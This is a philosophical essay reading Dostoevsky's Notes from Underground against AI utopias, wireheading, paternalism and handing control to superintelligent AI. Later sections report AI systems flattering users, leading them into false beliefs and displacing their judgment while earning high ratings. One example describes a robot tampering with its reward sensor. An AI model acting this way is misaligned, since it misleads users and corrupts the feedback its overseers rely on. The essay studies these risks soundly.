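Rummens and Cuypers suggest a better policy than defying every prediction out of spite. People can reject a prediction when they have a reason to, such as learning that the predictor means to manipulate them, and otherwise go along with it. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control", and think that people could have it even in a deterministic universe. It is harder to exploit than spite, because a planner can't get someone to go left just by predicting that they will go right. But it doesn't protect anyone from a planner who keeps the prediction secret.

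### "No one is touching my free will"

At the end of chapter VIII the gentlemen protest that they are leaving the Underground Man's will alone and only want it to agree with his interests. This is odd, since they opened the chapter by laughing that "there is no such thing as choice in reality". But it is a good reply, and many philosophers would accept a version of it. Compatibilists hold that a person can be free even if determinism is true. Roughly, they think you act freely when you do what you want for your own reasons and nobody forces you, whatever caused those wants and reasons.

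Rummens and Cuypers give an example that supports the gentlemen's side. Someone predicts that tomorrow you will help your neighbour fix the shed. You see no good reason not to, so you help. The prediction was correct because it fitted your character, and it is hard to see how being predicted made you any less free. If being predictable doesn't take away freedom, the tables by themselves don't either.

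The narrator answers, "Twice two makes four without my will. As if free will meant that!" He seems to mean that if the result is already certain, his willing it adds nothing. This is mistaken as an objection to determinism. Twice two makes four whatever anyone wants, but if the man at the fork goes left because he wants to, he would have gone right if he had wanted that instead. Ismael says that the past determines what people do by way of their decisions, so a decision that has causes still affects what happens.

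The answer works much better against a planner. Suppose a planner has decided that the man will go left, and will adjust his wishes until he does. Had the man first wanted to go right, the planner would have changed that wish. The man goes left whatever he originally wanted, just as the narrator says twice two makes four whatever he wants. The narrator's image of the piano-key covers both prediction and planning, because a key obeys the laws of nature and is also played by somebody, but he should worry about the player rather than the laws.

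*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes the usual philosophical example of a person in this position, in which a manipulator secretly shapes a victim's state of mind so that the victim voluntarily does what the manipulator wants. Many philosophers report a strong intuition that the victim isn't free. Opponents of compatibilism argue that if manipulation destroys freedom, so does determinism, since people don't choose the hidden causes of their actions whether those causes come from a manipulator or from nature.

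One possible answer is that the manipulator has purposes for the victim, and nature has none. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) discusses this as "independence from foreign wills", though it denies that people need such independence to be morally responsible. It also points out that a manipulator doesn't need determinism, which would let him be certain of success, because he can succeed without being infallible. So even if the Underground Man proved that nothing fixes his actions in advance, the gentlemen might still get him to go left nine times out of ten. He could also be free of the gentlemen even if everything he did had a cause, as long as they didn't interfere with him.

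It is hard to say which influences count as another person's control, because parents and teachers also try to change what people want. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A teacher can usually tell her pupils what she is trying to do and still succeed. A planner who announces "right" to make a man go left would fail if he told the man why. If this test is right, the Underground Man would gain more by making the gentlemen publish their tables than by proving that they could never compile them.

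### The road and the chess game

In Chapter IX, the narrator supposes that the planners have succeeded and asks what people would do then. He says man is a creative animal who makes roads "wherever they may lead", and that making them may matter more than where they go. Man may also love destruction because he is "instinctively afraid of attaining his object". Perhaps he only loves building the edifice "and does not want to live in it", and will leave it to the sheep and the ants when it is finished. Ants are content with the ant-heap, which they began with and will probably end with, but man is more like a chess player, who "loves the process of the game, not the end of it". The narrator says complete certainty "is not life, gentlemen, but is the beginning of death". Workmen who finish a job can collect their pay, go to the tavern and end up at the police station, which keeps them busy for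 a week, but mankind would have nowhere to go after reaching its goal.

The narrator puts most of this as a "perhaps", and it is true of some goals. Plenty of people feel flat after a success they have worked towards for years. But other goals are worth having for themselves, such as relief from toothache. The narrator also can't know what finishing is like, since he says in chapter V that he has never been able to begin or finish anything. In the same chapter he describes taking offence on purpose and twice trying to fall in love, all out of boredom, and since then he has inherited six thousand roubles and given up his job. His life is decent evidence that having nothing to do makes people miserable, but little evidence that getting what they want does.

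Farrell hears an echo of Blaise Pascal in this chapter. Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician and religious writer, observed that "we prefer the hunt to the capture". He thought people chase things to distract themselves from their own emptiness, and that only Christ can cure this. The Underground Man notices the same restlessness but has no cure, and treats it as a joke. If Pascal is right, people would be just as restless in a hovel as in the palace, and a planner could fairly say that his building was not to blame. To object to the palace itself, the Underground Man needs the stronger idea, which he also tries out, that striving is "life itself" and the palace would end it.

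Another of Pascal's remarks makes that idea harder to defend. He says a gambler would be unhappy if he were given each morning the money he might win that day, on condition that he didn't play, but would be bored if he played for nothing. The gambler has to want the prize, even though the prize alone won't content him. Similarly, chess is a poor game if neither player is trying to win, and road-builders would probably lose heart if they learned that nobody wanted to go where the road led. People can't live on process alone, because the process depends on their caring about the end.

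A society could also solve the problems of food and housing for good and still leave people with things to pursue. A chess player who finishes a game can set up the pieces and play again. In Chernyshevsky's palace people have enough to eat, and in the evening they dance for its own sake. They could also bring up children or learn the violin, and no one can finish either of these for everyone else.

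The narrator could reply that his palace goes further. In chapter VII the gentlemen say that "every possible question will vanish in the twinkling of an eye", because all the answers will be available. A chemist there could still work on a problem without looking up the solution, as people do crosswords with the answers at the back. But if she became a chemist to cure people, her research is now a hobby, because the index already has the cure. She has lost the chance to find something that others need, a real loss that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored in writing about a "solved world". That loss has to be weighed against the interests of patients, who would rather have the cure today than wait a year for her to discover it.

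### In defence of suffering

The narrator moves from the love of striving to the love of pain. He asks whether man might be "just as fond of suffering" as of well-being, and declares that "suffering is the sole origin of consciousness". He offers almost no argument for this, and "sole" is surely too strong, since people also become aware of things by enjoying them. He recalls that he first called consciousness a misfortune, but insists that man would not give it up for any satisfaction. He says that mathematical certainty would leave nothing to do or understand, whereas a conscious man can at least flog himself now and then, which will "liven you up".

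The Underground Man's joke contains a better argument. He says suffering is unthinkable in the Palace of Crystal because it "means doubt, negation", and a palace that anyone could doubt would be no good. But if the planners made it impossible to feel that anything was missing, the residents couldn't notice the planners' mistakes. People therefore have a good reason to keep their capacity for dissatisfaction, even in a society that seems to have satisfied them. This claim is much more modest than the one about consciousness, and it doesn't require anyone to be in pain for long.

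It doesn't justify making other people suffer. A marathon runner may value a race partly because it hurts, but she chose to enter and can stop. Her valuing the pain doesn't entitle anyone to force her to run. The narrator's own examples blur this distinction between chosen and imposed suffering. In chapter IV, his educated man with toothache enjoys moaning, and keeps his whole family awake for that pleasure. In chapter VII, the narrator recalls that Cleopatra was said to stick gold pins into her slave-girls for amusement, but he doesn't consider the girls' view of it. He predicts that people in the palace will be so bored that they will be "thankful for the gold pins".

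A planner could take the praise of struggle as an instruction. He might calculate how much hardship each resident needs, and wreck a bridge every few years to give the road-builders work. The Underground Man ought to hate this more than the cakes and the comfort, because the planner would be calculating his suffering too. In the end he says that he is arguing for his own caprice, and for "its being guaranteed to me when necessary", rather than for suffering or well-being. On that view suffering matters as something people should be free to take on, which is a reason to let them attempt painful and difficult things. He doesn't say who should guarantee this freedom.

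## How the passage bears on AI utopias, wireheading and paternalism

Few writers on AI cite *Notes from Underground*, and some who turn to Dostoevsky prefer *Demons* or the Grand Inquisitor chapter of *The Brothers Karamazov*. Epstein and Claude (2026) cite it in *Dubito Ergo Sum*, but for its narrator rather than the Crystal Palace. Their article is mainly a conference paper in which the language model Claude Opus 4.1 describes its own existence, with a preface by Mikhail Epstein, a scholar of Russian literature. The paper reminds Epstein of the Underground Man because both Claude and the Underground Man seem to him to have an excess of consciousness that they can embody only in words. He soon drops the comparison because he finds Claude kinder than Dostoevsky's hero and likes that it helps only when asked.

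Epstein casts the AI as the Underground Man, but in arguments about utopia it would more naturally be one of the gentlemen he addresses. Dostoevsky wrote nothing about AI, so using the passage against it extends the passage to a new subject, and it applies much better to some proposals than to others.

### Utopias with nothing left to do

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology is about as good as it can get and society is well run. Machines would do all the paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, technology would also remove the practical reason for most other activities. People exercise to get fit, but a drug could make them fit. They practise the violin to learn to play it, but a device might write the skill into their brains. A machine might even bring up their children better than they could.

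This is a harsher prospect than living in a society that has merely met the need for food and housing, because people could do most difficult things only by ignoring an easier way.

Bostrom offers several defences. People could still feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain on foot. People take up these goals partly to have something to strive for, and the goals rule out short cuts. Other people and shared traditions could also give them purposes. If your sister wants you in particular to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't replace you.

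The Underground Man can't object to artificial purposes in general, because he himself brings up chess, which is one. He would have a stronger objection if the AI assigned them. In chapter VIII he dreads a time when "one will be able to desire nothing but by the calendar", and a resident whose planner schedules a passion for mountaineering in June is in roughly that position. The wedding example answers him better, because your sister didn't invent her wish to keep you occupied and a planner can't fulfil it for you.

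In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander imagines a person who whispers a request for a five-hundred-storey palace with a thousand servants and immediately gets it. The Underground Man's complaint about compulsion mostly fails here, since he could have a hovel instead, or a palace he is free to stick his tongue out at. But refusing would no longer require any sacrifice from him or affect anyone. "It is sometimes very pleasant, too, to smash things," he says in chapter IX, and in this world he could smash the palace every evening and find it restored the next morning. That is more or less the guaranteed caprice he asks for, and it sounds hollow. He would do better to ask that some of his actions make a lasting difference.

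Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, took up this problem in a series of essays on "fun theory", his name for the study of what would make a future worth living in. His summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, begins by telling designers of a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while, rather than the moment when that person hears the good news. A heaven with no work and streets of gold appeals to a tired peasant, but it might not be so much fun two months later. Dostoevsky's narrator has the same suspicion in chapter VII, where he says that life in the palace may be "frightfully dull".

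Yudkowsky thinks dullness is a fault in a utopia's design, not a reason to distrust designers, as the Underground Man does. He points out that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so a good future would remove drudgery but keep worthwhile challenges. It would also leave people in charge of their own lives. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay in the series, he worries that a very powerful AI could make people's choices pointless by helping them too much. He suggests that it might improve the background rules of the world and then leave people to live under them.

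This would meet most of the complaints in chapter IX. But a superintelligence would presumably foresee what everybody would do under each set of rules, so in choosing the rules it might be choosing their lives. If it would have kept the same rules whatever a particular woman went on to do, it has only foreseen her life. But if it searched a million sets of rules for one under which she becomes a doctor, it has chosen her career, even if it never speaks to her.

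### Wireheading and the hen-house

Alexander says that, at worst, someone in a deep utopia who can't think of anything else to do can turn to wireheading and live in perfect bliss forever. Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss this out of hand. Wireheading here means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on a person's brain or desires, without changing their circumstances. The idea goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

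AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean a machine tampering with its own reward signal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera and leave the floor dirty. The Underground Man's arguments don't bear on this problem, because he is concerned with whether contented people could still be missing something.

Chapter X at first seems to reject engineered contentment. The narrator says he might creep into a hen-house to get out of the rain, but he wouldn't call it a palace out of gratitude for the shelter. The gentlemen laugh and say that in the rain a hen-house is as good as a mansion. He agrees that this would be true if people lived only to keep out of the rain. But he wants a mansion, and he would rather be laughed at than "pretend that I am satisfied when I am hungry".

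However, if the procedure works, a wirehead really is satisfied and isn't pretending. The narrator's remark applies to a hungry man who says he is full, and it is less clear what it implies about a man whose hunger has been removed.

The narrator is an awkward ally for critics of wireheading because, taken literally, he goes on to ask for his desires to be changed. "Well, do change it," he tells the gentlemen, meaning his preference for the mansion. A little later he says, "Destroy my desires, eradicate my ideals, show me something better", and promises to follow them if they do. He would even let them cut off his tongue, out of gratitude, if they could arrange things so that he lost all desire to stick it out.

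"Destroy my desires" can also be read less literally. Just before he offers up his tongue, he says that what he resented was perhaps that the planners had never built anything "at which one could not put out one's tongue". This is compatible with his earlier complaint that nobody would be able to put out a tongue at the palace, because there he objects to a palace that prevents people from mocking it, and here he wants a building that gives them no reason to. He would then lose the desire, as a theatre critic stops sneering when he finally sees a good play. This reading fits both "show me something better" and the argument for faith that the censors cut. Dostoevsky probably had it in mind, although "destroy my desires" is a strange way to ask for such a building.

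On either reading, the narrator objects much more clearly to false satisfaction than to changed desires. Suppose a man longs for his wife to love him again, and takes a drug that leaves him content without her love. It would be false to tell him he now has what he wanted. But if he understands this and would still rather stop longing, nothing in chapter X shows he has made a mistake. In chapter IX the narrator objects to people who want to reform man's will "in accordance with science and good sense", but he does so by asking how they know the change would be an improvement. They also propose to change other people, while the man who takes the drug is changing himself.

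In the essay *Wireheading Done Right*, the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson complains that few people seriously try to make the case for engineered happiness. He defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time. Critics often treat this prospect as enough to refute any theory on which only pleasure matters, and he suggests that they may do so partly because hedonism is unfashionable and rejecting it looks sophisticated.

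This seems fair, since some people are born with a sunny temperament and hardly anyone thinks these people are living in a hen-house. A wirehead doesn't have to resemble a rat that can't leave its lever, either. The philosopher David Pearce has long proposed replacing pain with "gradients of bliss", so that people would feel better or worse without ever feeling bad. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel less wonderful and pull his hand away. He could also notice that his society was going wrong, since that would lower his mood too. This answers much of the worry that contented people couldn't detect a planner's mistakes.

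It is harder to say what should happen when this person's wife dies. If his happiness barely dips, he seems to have lost part of what loving her meant. If it falls far enough to count as grief, he isn't happy all the time. Pearce could reply that the dip might be deep enough to make the man stop work and remember her, without hurting. Whether that would still be grief depends on what feelings are for, which people dispute and the Underground Man can't settle.

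### Overruling people for their own good

Suppose an AI system decides that the Underground Man should have his liver treated. It could have him carried to a clinic against his will and for his own good, which would be paternalism. It could instead adjust him until he wanted to go, without ever acting against the wishes he had at the time. It could also try to persuade him.

The passage offers its most direct objection to forcing him into the clinic, although the strength of that objection depends on how bad his liver is and how much weight his choice deserves. The adjustment is more troubling, because it changes him into someone who wouldn't complain. Chapter X helps explain what is wrong with that. The narrator asks the gentlemen to change his preference by showing him something better that would "allure" him, so he would presumably get to judge the alternative first. An AI that altered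 him secretly would not give him that chance.

Writers on AI are now arguing about a much larger version of this, which they call "handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes it as people ceding control of their future to a godlike AI and being kept in comfort in a civilisation they no longer direct. She cites a recent essay by Scott Alexander, who would rather let such an AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

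Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, refuses in a tone much closer to the Underground Man's. "I do not consent," he writes. But his main argument is about disagreement more than caprice. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so an AI has no single set of wishes to carry out, and a permanent peace would leave some wills permanently on the losing side. The Underground Man fits this description. In chapter I he says he has felt "opposite elements" swarming in him all his life, and a planner who satisfied one would frustrate another.

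Zhou and the narrator also both fear permanence. The Crystal Palace frightens the narrator partly because it "can never be destroyed" (chapter X). People can tolerate a lot of bad government if they can remove it later, but they may not be able to remove a superintelligence.

A supporter of handover could answer that a benevolent AI would know how much people care about running their own affairs, and would let them. Zhou half hopes for this, and says the machine may "hand the pen right back" if people write forcefully enough about what they want. But people would then be governing themselves with the AI's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The Underground Man wants his caprice guaranteed, and permission that the AI can withdraw doesn't guarantee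 it.

Some people expect handover but don't see it as a utopia. The employee of a big AI company whom Teslo quotes told her it wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

That argument supports handover as a shelter, like the hen-house the narrator says he might creep into to avoid getting wet. He could consistently accept handover on those terms, as long as nobody made him call it a utopia. He would have more trouble with its permanence. The employee was talking about losing control for good, and the narrator refuses to accept "as the crown of my desires" a building with tenements for the poor "on a lease of a thousand years".

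### Do people resist or welcome it?

In chapter VII the narrator predicts a revolt. In the middle of general prosperity, a gentleman with a "reactionary and ironical" face will stand up, put his hands on his hips and propose to "kick over the whole show", simply so that people can live by their own foolish will again. The narrator is sure that the gentleman would find followers.

Attitudes to handing control of the world over to AI fit this fairly well. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public but mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence in AI safety. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recently denied supporting it, but Williams thinks Amodei's writings and other Anthropic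 leaders' statements suggest otherwise. However, people who dislike the idea of an AI running the world can still let one run much of their own lives.

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined how people already use AI. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, for ones that might lead users to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some, Claude gave firm moral verdicts on people the user knew. In others, it wrote whole personal messages, which users apparently sent word for word.

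Users gave a thumbs-up to these potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Many had asked Claude what to do, so it wasn't overruling them. Ratings dropped below the usual level when there were signs that a user had adopted a value judgment or done something that wasn't really their own. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted later said they should have listened to their intuition. But users who had adopted a false belief, and seemed to have acted on it, kept rating their conversations favourably.

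The users with regrets behaved a little like the narrator, resenting the help once they noticed it had displaced their own judgment. The users with false beliefs were taking a hen-house for a mansion, and their high ratings are what one would expect from people who hadn't noticed the mistake. Such ratings can't show whether a system is serving someone or misleading them. If a company trains its models to earn high ratings, the models could become better at steering people without anyone planning it.

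A 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues supports this worry. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

None of this refutes the narrator's prediction of a revolt. The people in both studies could stop whenever they liked and still ran the rest of their lives themselves, so the results can't show what they would do in a world where "everything will be calculated and tabulated" (chapter VII). The narrator expects people to rebel against a planner who announces what is good for them. But the results suggest that they are much less likely to rebel against one that agrees with them and offers to do tasks for them, such as writing a letter.

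These users' approving ratings fit better with the narrator's remark on the last page of the novella, that people given more independence would soon beg for someone to control them again, than with his worry in chapter VII that people "will be thankful for the gold pins". In that chapter, the pins come from bored people in the palace who stick them into one another, not from the planners, and he fears that people will be glad of the pins because at least something is happening. He is predicting that comfort will make cruelty attractive, which neither study tested.

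Asking people whether they are satisfied at the time will therefore miss much of what worries the Underground Man. It would be more informative to tell them later what the system had done and why, and then ask whether they would want it to do the same again. Someone it had persuaded with good reasons could say yes, but someone it had flattered into a quarrel with his sister might not.
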